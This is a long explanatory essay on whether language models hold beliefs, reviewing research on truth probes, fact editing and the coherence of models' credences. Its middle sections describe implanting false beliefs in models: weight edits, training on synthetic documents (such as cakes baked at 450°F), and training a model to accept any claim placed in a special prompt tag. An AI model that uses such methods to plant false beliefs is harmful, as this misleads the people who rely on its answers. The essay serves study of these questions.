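Researchers with access to all the numbers inside a language model can try to find something like a separate record of one fact, delete it and see what else changes in the model's answers. Nobody can do this with Cynthia's belief about Lucky Lager. The experiments bear on what Ramsey and colleagues called propositional modularity, the idea that a believer can gain, lose or act on one belief at a time.

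A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through dozens of layers, which adjust them using the model's weights and information from earlier tokens. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a much higher probability than "banana". The weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything the model has stored from training must be in them. The lists of numbers, or activations, exist only while the model is processing a particular text.

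A probe is a second, much smaller model that sees only the activations. To build one for truth, researchers feed the language model statements they know to be true or false and record its activations, h, at some layer. They then look for a list of weights w and a number b such that

> p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Here w · h means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding up the results. If this works, w picks out a possible "truth direction" in the activations. Researchers can test it by steering, which means adding a multiple of w to the activations and seeing how the output changes.

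### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may still not be reading beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the readings should mostly be right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers. Davidson's principle of charity makes a similar demand of an interpreter.
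- Coherence: a high reading for "Paris is in France" should go with a low one for "Paris is not in France". Rewording a sentence shouldn't change the reading.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation. Suppose it advises someone to take an umbrella out in the rain. If researchers steer its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it might recommend a newspaper instead.

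A probe can be accurate on plain sentences but fail on their negations. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts. None of their sentences contained a negation, and when Levinstein and Herrmann added some, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. A probe would do about as badly if it ignored the word "not", perhaps because it had learned only to associate "Paris" with "capital of France". If it classified 80 per cent of the plain sentences correctly, it would classify only 20 per cent of their negations correctly, and so half of an equal mixture.

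Adding negations to the training sentences removes that problem but leaves others. Almost any true statement settled enough to train a probe on is also easy to check online and believed by most Westerners, which makes it hard to tell which of these properties the probe has learned. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that coherence can't separate them either, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

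Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to, and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard found the single-head results especially encouraging and concluded that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard theories of belief, such as minimal functionalism.

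Moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief, since people aren't perfectly coherent either. But coherence may be only moderate because the models represent some claims inconsistently, or because the probes detect something that only partly overlaps with truth. The steering results help a little, because they show that whatever the probes detect affects behaviour.

Even a perfect score on all four conditions wouldn't show that the model stores each belief separately. A single truth direction is supposed to work for every statement, so finding it is like finding the belief box without finding any of the sentences in it. A probe's reading also doesn't show whether the model looked an answer up or worked it out. A good probe might classify "112 is not divisible by 3" as true in a model that had never stored that claim, just as Cynthia needn't have stored the belief that she has fewer than 101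 beers.

Some of what probes find doesn't look like a set of separate items. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes models reading long sequences of symbols generated by a process that moves between hidden states. An ideal observer would assign a credence to each hidden state. With three states, those credences correspond to a point in a triangle, and linear probes can decode such points from the models' activations. Moving the point changes more than one credence, because the credences must add up to 1. This representation is closer to a map than to a list of sentences, though it concerns what the model has just read, not what it stored in training.

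### Stated and internal beliefs in games

If probes detect something like beliefs, their readings should help explain what a model does, even when they differ from the model's own answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied this with games where players lack some of the information they need. Three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) played a repeated game with two possible moves, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, where players try to identify the one who doesn't know a secret word. Just before each model acted, a probe estimated something hidden, such as the opponent's strategy or card, and the researchers also asked the model for its own estimate.

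The probe did better in all of the five comparisons except the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a different kind of readout. To check whether the probes were computing the answers themselves, the researchers also trained equally simple predictors on the raw information in the game. These predictors came close to the probes only for the opponent's strategy, which can largely be worked out by counting past moves. They stayed near chance on harder questions, such as what type of player the opponent was. So the models' activations contained conclusions that the models had partly worked out, even when the models reported them badly.

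The models often failed to act on these conclusions. Suppose move A earns 8 points if the opponent also plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while move B always earns 5. If the probe's estimate of the chance that the opponent plays A is 0.7, move A is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points, so a player with that belief should choose A. In the repeated game, following the probe's estimates would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama's own play got only 34.4 per cent of the way from random play to the best possible play. This was partly due to a bias towards the letter A. The model often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best move, but it was much less reliable when the best move was B.

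Steering also had weak effects. In the repeated game, it brought the models' play closer to the intended strategy in about 70 per cent of trials, and in poker it did no better than chance for gpt-oss. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt affected the models' moves more strongly, but didn't consistently improve their payoffs. These models are not the strongest available. In GPT-5.4 mini, where the researchers could study only stated beliefs, the gap between belief and action largely disappeared in games with two moves but returned in games with three.

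By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, this is weak evidence that the models used the belief. The larger models were most likely to make the best move in the condition where the opponent's type was hardest to decode with probes. This suggests that the models sometimes chose well without using the belief, and they may have chosen directly from the history of moves. Sobotka and colleagues say that their "beliefs" needn't be beliefs in the philosophical sense.

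Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, found a clearer link between internal states and answers. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B factual questions after asserting a wrong answer, for instance that Fiat made a particular Nissan car. While a model reasoned about the question, they copied its activations into a separate run of the same model, which generated a description of them. They counted how often each answer appeared in these descriptions.

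The score was the right answer's lead over the wrong one. In Gemma, the median was 0.45 when nobody had suggested a wrong answer and −0.35 when the prompt asserted one. Mentioning the wrong answer in a neutral sentence lowered the median only to 0.34, so the method detects more than whether a word has appeared. Llama's median fell from 0.61 to 0.21 when the prompt asserted a wrong answer.

Yalon and colleagues then amplified the answer that a model hadn't chosen. This moved the balance between the two answers in the right direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task. Chance alone would produce 50 per cent, and they counted a shift as a success even if the model still gave its original answer. The activations they amplified may also not have been beliefs. Activations that decode as "Fiat" may represent the company rather than the proposition that it made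 the car, and on most theories of belief only the proposition can be believed.

### Changing one fact

To find out how a model stores what it learned in training, researchers have to change its weights. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method, ROME, for editing a single fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. ROME treats one table of weights in the middle of the model, W, as a lookup table. Activations k for "Eiffel Tower" go in, and activations Wk, which help produce "Paris", come out. To make the table produce v, the activations for "Rome", one could change it like this (ROME's own formula is more complicated):

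> W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k now gives v. For any other input, the output changes in proportion to how much that input overlaps with k, so an input with no overlap gives the same output as before. This is how one could teach Network A that fish have eggs without changing its other answers. In a language model, however, the inputs for different subjects overlap, and later methods such as AlphaEdit search for changes that preserve a large sample of other facts.

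Early tests of model editing mostly checked whether a model would repeat the new fact. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues also tested its consequences. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as a sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. The editing methods they tested often failed to produce such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

A model's failure to update a fact's consequences after the fact is edited doesn't count against discrete storage. A model that stores facts and their consequences as separate sentences would behave this way until it inferred the new consequences. Discrete storage would be in doubt if changing one fact also altered unrelated facts.

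Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported another failure in 2023, which they called the "reversal curse". Models that learned "A is B" in training often couldn't answer questions that started from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of tested cases, but could name the celebrity when given the parent in only 33 per cent. If the model had stored a sentence that it could retrieve from either name, both questions should have been about equally easy. The information seems more like Elga and Rayo's ordinary telephone directory, which you can search easily only by name. The failure depends partly on how models are trained, since Olga Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced it in 2024 by also training models on text in reverse order.

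Models can usually reverse such a statement if it is in the prompt, and they also seem to keep items in the prompt apart quite well. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes how a model follows what characters in a story believe. The model attaches an address to a piece of information and later uses a matching pointer to retrieve it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied what happens when a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue although it is red. The model answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup, and Steele, Wen and Han trace the difference to two separable mechanisms. Both papers study beliefs that the model attributes to characters, but their results show that it can retrieve one item without retrieving another. The evidence for discrete items is better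 for what a model has just read than for what it learned in training.

### Cakes at 450°F

A model that repeats an edited fact but draws no conclusions from it hardly seems to believe it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant facts more deeply. They gave 24 false facts, one at a time, mainly to Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods: stating the fact in a persuasive prompt, editing the weights with AlphaEdit, or training the model on synthetic documents. A language model wrote tens of thousands of these documents, including articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. In one such world, people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

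To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered indirectly. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the mistake in a text that assumed the fact was true, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

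AlphaEdit did badly on both kinds of test and often implanted one aspect of the story without the rest. Models given the persuasive prompt used the fact in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Training on documents worked well on both kinds of test unless the fact was absurd. Longer reasoning made little difference. For example, one model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

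A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law behaved less consistently. It used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The Australian fire commanders also gave different answers depending on the task. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that the model has two beliefs in separate fragments, while Schwitzgebel could call it an in-between case, and the test results don't favour either description.

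Standard truth probes classified most of the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false, whether researchers had implanted the facts by training the model on documents or by prompting it. But prompted models often abandoned the implanted fact when challenged, so these probes couldn't distinguish a claim that a model would maintain from one that it would abandon.

Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by training on synthetic documents. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The researchers found that one probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have relied on that difference.

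Training a model on documents is an imprecise way to change one belief. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) changed related beliefs, as it should, but also changed unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion parameters left unrelated beliefs unchanged more reliably, but didn't always update the related ones.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training a model with 8 billion parameters on documents about one false fact had a broader side effect. The model became worse at telling real things from newly invented ones, such as a substance called "orrenite". They measured this ability by subtracting the average probability the model gave to 24 fictional things being real from the average for 24 real things. The model's scores on three standard tests of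 knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

These side effects are the best evidence here against discrete storage, but they aren't conclusive. A more precise editing method might change the same fact without causing them.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried to make one model believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag each time, and then tested it on new facts. On simple questions, the model acted on the tagged claim without mentioning the prompt 9 per cent of the time before training and 86 per cent after training on 10,000 facts. In a related test, words such as "false" and "wrong" were about as weakly represented in the model's activations as in those of a model trained directly on the fact.

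Yet the model can't have stored these claims in its weights, because it had never seen them in training. It had learned instead to treat whatever was in the tag as true. It gave up the claims more easily under pressure than models trained directly on them, but the two kinds of model performed almost equally well on some of the other tests. So neither a model's answers nor its activations reliably show whether it has a stored belief.

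### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, offer a possible explanation of why changing one fact is so hard. They compared small networks that draw a picture by computing the colour of each point from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the others in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures, including a skull.

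The two skulls looked almost identical, but the networks that produced them were organised very differently. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open or close the skull's mouth without affecting the rest of the face. Similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any feature of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representations "fractured", meaning that information which belongs together is split up or repeated in unconnected places, and "entangled", meaning that features which should be independent affect one another.

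If language models are organised like this, that would explain both kinds of editing failure. When information about cake baking is fractured, an edit in one place will leave the model using the old temperature in other tasks. When it is entangled with other information, the edit will also affect information unrelated to cakes. A fractured store would also be disorderly in Bendaña and Mandelbaum's sense, because it would hold the same information more than once.

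But the evidence comes from tiny networks that each learned a single picture and never had to handle a new one. A language model learns from a large and varied body of text, which may or may not make it better organised. Kumar and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis about large models. The Picbreeder networks also show that a neural network need not be tangled, so storing information in weights isn't enough to make Ramsey and colleagues' argument apply to a network.

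The skulls also show that behaviour alone can't settle the question, because two networks can produce the same output and work very differently inside. A probe can't settle it either, because it can find a single direction that tracks truth even when the underlying information is scattered. A better test would be to make the smallest change to a model's weights that raises the oven temperature it gives for cakes. If beliefs are discrete and the model also reasons from them, its recipes, oven code and maintenance estimates should all change, while its beliefs about bread should stay the same. AlphaEdit is designed to leave other facts unchanged, but its edits did not carry over to related tasks. Training on documents carried the change over much better, but in smaller models it also disturbed beliefs unrelated to the implanted fact.

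## Whether language models' beliefs cohere, and who holds them, 2025 to 2026

We can ask whether a language model's answers fit together even if nobody can pick out separate beliefs in its weights. Since 2025 several groups have tested this by asking models for probabilities and decisions as well as plain answers.

Consistency is a standard for yes-or-no beliefs, while credences have to be coherent, which means obeying the laws of probability. For instance, credences in a claim and its denial must add up to 1.

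Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that there is beer in Sydney's fridge and, in another conversation, a probability of 0.5 that there is none. The two add up to 1.2. If we treat these probabilities as prices, the model would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is beer, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model loses 20 cents whatever is in the fridge. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) sets out Bruno de Finetti's theorem that credences are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), it makes no difference if the bets are placed in separate conversations.

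Credences can also fail to match actions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, imagine a model that gives an event a 60 per cent probability but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the bet wins 2 points or loses 1, it gains 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, and it is worth taking at any probability above one third. The refusal suggests a credence below one third, unless the model is avoiding risk.

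### Adding up the parts

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that current models nearly always pass the simple test with a claim and its denial. Potash's main test was harder. It used the law of total probability, under which a claim's probability must equal the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and gives a probability of 0.6 that the source is careful. It gives the latest report a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The report's overall probability should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. A model that answers 0.85 when asked directly is incoherent, although no two of its answers contradict each other.

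Potash put such questions to seven models, each in a new conversation. The direct answer differed from the calculated one by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had a gap equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50 per cent. All the models did well on simple calculations where the prompt stated every number. The gaps were largest when the prompt described claims with several linked parts in words, but some models were also incoherent about such claims when the prompt gave every number.

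As with Converse's voters, some of the variation could be noise, so Potash asked some questions in three different wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, whereas many of Gemini's persisted. Averaging several answers would therefore shrink GLM's gaps much more than Gemini's. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly right on most questions but persistently off on a few. Even GPT-6.1 Sol showed a small persistent incoherence.

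Every model's direct answers tended to be less accurate where the gap between the two estimates of the same probability was larger. This is partly unavoidable, since two very different estimates can't both be close to the truth.

### Updating on evidence

Bayes' theorem specifies how much a credence should change in response to new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models update this way, using short texts in which, for example, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favourite author. If a model gives that sentence four times the probability when the speaker's favourite is Jane Austen as when it is Shakespeare, reading the sentence should multiply the model's odds on Austen against Shakespeare by four.

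The models usually adjusted their odds in the right direction but not far enough. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average relationship implies that evidence that should multiply the odds by four would multiply them by only about 1.9. The correlation between the expected and actual changes ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters.

These numbers may not be credences, because they are probabilities of words. "Austen" might be improbable as the next word because a writer would probably put "Jane" first. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street's argument that nobody knows how to get from the probability of a string of words to a credence in what it means. Keeling and Street also distrust a model's stated confidence, because the model generates it partly at random. They distrust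 the consistency of repeated answers too, because users can change it by adjusting the settings. These are good reasons not to rely on one measurement, but they are less of a problem for studies that check several against each other.

### Saying and doing

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions on four medical tasks. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout how likely each patient was to have a condition, and in a separate conversation asked for a diagnosis, which the models could decline to give.

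Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of being ill, then diagnoses 20 of them as ill. If the 30 per cent reflected all the model's information, those 20 should be ill no more often than the other 80. But in all sixteen combinations of model and task (counting GPT-5 twice, at two levels of reasoning), the decisions contained information about who was ill that the stated probabilities did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 5 to 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama.

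Yamin and colleagues also tested a version of the law of total probability, and no model was consistently the best. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities well weren't necessarily more coherent, so a model can apparently act quite consistently on incoherent credences.

Smolin and Wilder instead inferred a model's belief from its behaviour. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked the model sixteen questions about the same unknown fact. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then tried to explain all sixteen answers with a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

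For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers put other answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

The researchers also described equivalent decisions in three ways: as a probability threshold, as costs for different mistakes, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet. The strongest models hardly showed such effects.

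This looks like one of Dennett's real patterns, because a single number replaces a much longer list of answers. But the test covers one question at a time, so a model could have a steady credence about each patient even if its credences about different subjects don't fit together.

### Beliefs alongside other beliefs

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured the stability of a model's belief by pairing it with each of the other claims the model didn't reject, and counting how often the model still held the belief when they took the other claim as given. In their example, a model supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile.

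They used probes on twelve open models. The average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for definitions of words. At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs in any setting were exactly coherent, but small changes to the probabilities would have made the rest coherent. These changes were typically about 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words.

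Some of this incoherence may come from the probes. The researchers trained them to classify both simple statements and statements of the form "Given x, P", and errors on either kind would make a coherent model look incoherent.

Dies and colleagues also tested whether stability mattered for behaviour. They matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then had a simulated user challenge each answer three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effect was clearly above zero in only 11. Stability isn't always good, since a model that never gives up a false belief would score highly.

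### Does disorder decline with capability?

| Study | Models | Did more capable or larger models do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | Base models, not yet trained as assistants, up to about 15 billion parameters | Yes: updating was closer to Bayes' theorem in larger models |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout | Yes for matching decisions to stated probabilities, no clear pattern for coherence |
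| Smolin and Wilder | Nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes |
| Dies and colleagues | Twelve open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025 | No consistent link between size and stability |
| Potash | Seven recent models | Partly: GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but DeepSeek V4-Pro had persistent errors |

The evidence that disorder declines is fairly good for how models answer questions about a single unknown fact, but weaker for how their beliefs fit together. The null result from Dies and colleagues doesn't conflict much with the other results, because size is only a rough guide to capability and none of their models is recent. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain why some models are more coherent. In Potash's study, the two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400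 to 7,200.

### Which thing has the beliefs?

When a person contradicts herself, both statements clearly come from one person, but a language model's answers may come from many conversations running at once, none of which has access to the others. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore proposes testing coherence both within a conversation and across separate ones. A model that fails only the test across conversations might be one incoherent believer or several coherent believers that disagree.

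*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) summarizes the philosopher David Chalmers's discussion of what could hold a language model's beliefs. It lists four candidates: the model itself, the hardware running it, a "virtual instance" of the model that may be spread over several machines, and a thread that continues through a conversation. The hardware is an awkward choice because one machine can serve many users, and different machines can handle successive messages from the same user. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues for a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation.

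Beliefs might also belong to the characters that a model plays. If a model writes dialogue for a pirate who thinks the Earth is flat, few people would say that the model has contradicted what it learned in training about the Earth's shape. But the helpful assistant that users normally talk to may also be a character. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) add two candidates, roughly a character within one conversation and the same character wherever the model adopts it, because researchers have found directions in models' activations that organise these characters' dispositions. Keeling and Street (2026) locate characters in the conversation rather than inside the model, and think of them as real patterns.

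Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much a model's probability judgments depend on the reasoning that precedes them. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about each case without settling on a number, and collected five different trains of thought per case. They then continued each one five times, asking for a probability. Across 30 cases in each area, about half of the variation in answers to the same case depended on which train of thought the model had followed. The answers still helped predict decisions made after a different train of thought, but usually less well than decisions made after the same one.

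So different conversations with a model have much in common, presumably because they use the same weights, but they can reach different conclusions. We can't tell from this how many believers there are. Sydney might reach different conclusions on Monday and Thursday, depending on whether she thinks of the bottles or her brother's heavy bag, but she would be the same person both days. We count her as one believer partly because she can remember on Thursday what she thought on Monday. Separate conversations with a model usually have no such link, which is a reason to side with Chalmers.

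On Chalmers's view, though, much of the incoherence that Potash measured is disagreement between believers, because Potash asked each question in a separate conversation. As in Jaśkowski's discussion, each speaker is consistent but the speakers contradict one another. This seems to make consistency too easy, because if each new answer can have a new believer, nothing a model does could count as inconsistent. The view is more plausible for a long conversation, where a believer has time to contradict itself. For some purposes, it also doesn't matter whether the incoherence is within one believer or between several. A company that pays for all its model's bets will lose money on a Dutch book either way.

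Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that a model's weights store standing representations and its activations contain occurrent ones. This would allow a compromise in which the network holds the standing belief that Paris is in France, while the belief that a particular player is the werewolf belongs only to one conversation.

### Quasi-belief and belief*

Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to discuss such questions without first deciding whether models really believe anything. A system quasi-believes that P if, on an appropriate interpretation of its behaviour, it believes that P. Interpretationists would simply call this belief. Chalmers doesn't endorse or reject interpretationism here. He thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs.

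Congdon objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' remarks into questions, would have quasi-desires too. But ELIZA followed a short list of rules, and nobody has a similarly short list for GPT-5.6 Terra. Someone who knew ELIZA's rules could predict its replies without mentioning what it wanted, so by Dennett's standard there is little reason to credit it with desires.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel starts from superficialism, the view that what something believes depends only on fairly observable facts about it, not on its inner architecture. Schwitzgebel's own version counts conscious experience as part of the surface. On this view, an alien with a completely different brain would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it recoiled from them, refused to buy them, and thought less of people who wore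 them.

A system with no conscious experience could then be at best an in-between case of a believer. Since people may disagree about machine consciousness for a long time, Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*", which makes no assumption about consciousness. Roughly, a language model believes* that P if:

- it consistently says so, or something similar, when asked;
- it often uses P where P is relevant to something else it is writing;
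- it rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies what obviously follows;
- it commonly draws straightforward conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence.

These conditions are deliberately vague, like those for being an extravert. One of the models with implanted facts in the last section still gave 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes after reasoning about the usual temperature, and it comes close to meeting the conditions. Another used an inverse cube law of gravity in physics problems but criticised it elsewhere, so it does not come close.

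Schwitzgebel thinks that current models generally fall short of belief*, but may believe* pieces of common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. His examples of failure come from early 2025. ChatGPT 4.5 changed its answer about whether waffles were better than eggs. Asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, and later in the same reply cobalt. Models have improved a lot since then, so his general verdict may be out of date.

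Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk in practice. If a hospital robot leaves some pills in a drawer, someone secretly moves them, and the robot goes back to the drawer to get them, people will say that it thinks the pills are still there. They may eventually find it pedantic to ask whether the robot "really" thinks so.

### Representations, actions and contexts

Goldstein and Levinstein look beyond orderly output for internal representations and stable dispositions to act, and they think models clearly have the representations. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they altered the representation of a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board.

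Even so, this model may be quite disorderly inside. Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that Othello-GPT represents the board using many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than a single consistent procedure. Most of its moves are legal because the rules together usually give the right result.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have stable dispositions to act. Models that write software can make a plan, carry it out over many steps and change it when a test fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and goals. But users set those goals, each session usually starts without memory of earlier ones, and a small change in wording can alter what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

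Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. One is that each session produces a separate agent, which is close to Chalmers's view. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. If the second reply is right, a model's internal beliefs should stay the same when its answers change. Yalon and colleagues found that asserting a wrong answer in the prompt changed what they decoded from Gemma's activations, so at least in their experiment, the instability seems to affect more than what the model says. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive.

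Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside models can settle such questions unless researchers also study behaviour in many contexts. They argue that probes are too crude to distinguish believing a claim from accepting it for some purpose. Suppose Sydney has guests coming and can't risk running out of beer. She might shop as if the fridge were empty while believing it probably isn't. To tell the difference, you would have to change the stakes and see whether she still treated the fridge as empty. They raise the same problem about fragmented beliefs, which show up only when you compare contexts.

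They borrow an analogy from neuroscience. Some fish find objects with weak electric fields, and researchers first studied them by applying signals to the whole fish. The researchers realised that prey produce much more local signals only after they watched the fish hunt. When they used local signals in their experiments, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

This is a good argument against relying on a probe that has seen only isolated sentences. But researchers can also run probes in many contexts, and if the readings changed from one kind of conversation to another, that would be evidence that the model's beliefs are fragmented. Behavioural evidence also has limits, as the example of the two networks that drew the same skull shows. Smolin and Wilder's bets already provide some of the evidence that Friedman and Duede want for distinguishing belief from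 acceptance. When the stakes changed, the strongest models changed their decisions roughly as they should, and the same estimated credence still predicted what they did. Both results are what we would expect from a believer.

### Is there a double standard?

People contradict themselves too, as Smolin and Wilder point out. Many of the voters Converse studied switched sides between interviews. Participants in the choice blindness experiments defended the opposite of what they had marked, and Australian fire commanders reversed their predictions when a fire had a different label. People also commit the conjunction fallacy, rating "A and B" as more likely than A alone. Yet we don't usually conclude that people have no beliefs. If models whose direct and calculated probabilities differ by less than two percentage points aren't coherent enough to be believers, it is hard to see how people could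 be. Schwitzgebel likewise warns against setting the standard for belief too high.

The best argument on the other side is that people who contradict themselves can also make lasting corrections and have many true beliefs. When Lewis noticed that his beliefs about Princeton conflicted, he gave up two of them for good. A user can point out a model's mistake, get an apology, and find the same mistake in a new conversation the next day. Davidson would add that we can make sense of Sydney's mistakes about beer only because she is right about so much else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reply about manganese gave iron the atomic number 27 and then, a few lines later, 26. A person who did that would seem to be guessing, and we might not credit them with any belief about iron's atomic number.

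Neither difference justifies a general rule that machines have no beliefs. Some people with amnesia can't carry a correction forward to the next day, but they still have beliefs. The point about guessing also applies to people. If Claude had no belief about which element was two places to the right of manganese, then a voter who takes a new side on public housing at every interview may have no belief about public housing. It makes more sense to judge both people and models claim by claim. By that standard, even the models of early 2025 would have a belief, or at least a belief*, about the capital of France.

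Researchers may still need to test a language model in more ways than they would test a person before crediting it with the same belief. We know from long experience roughly where people are reliable, so when Sydney tells us where her fridge is, we can assume she also knows what a fridge is for. With language models, we often don't know which other abilities go with a correct answer.
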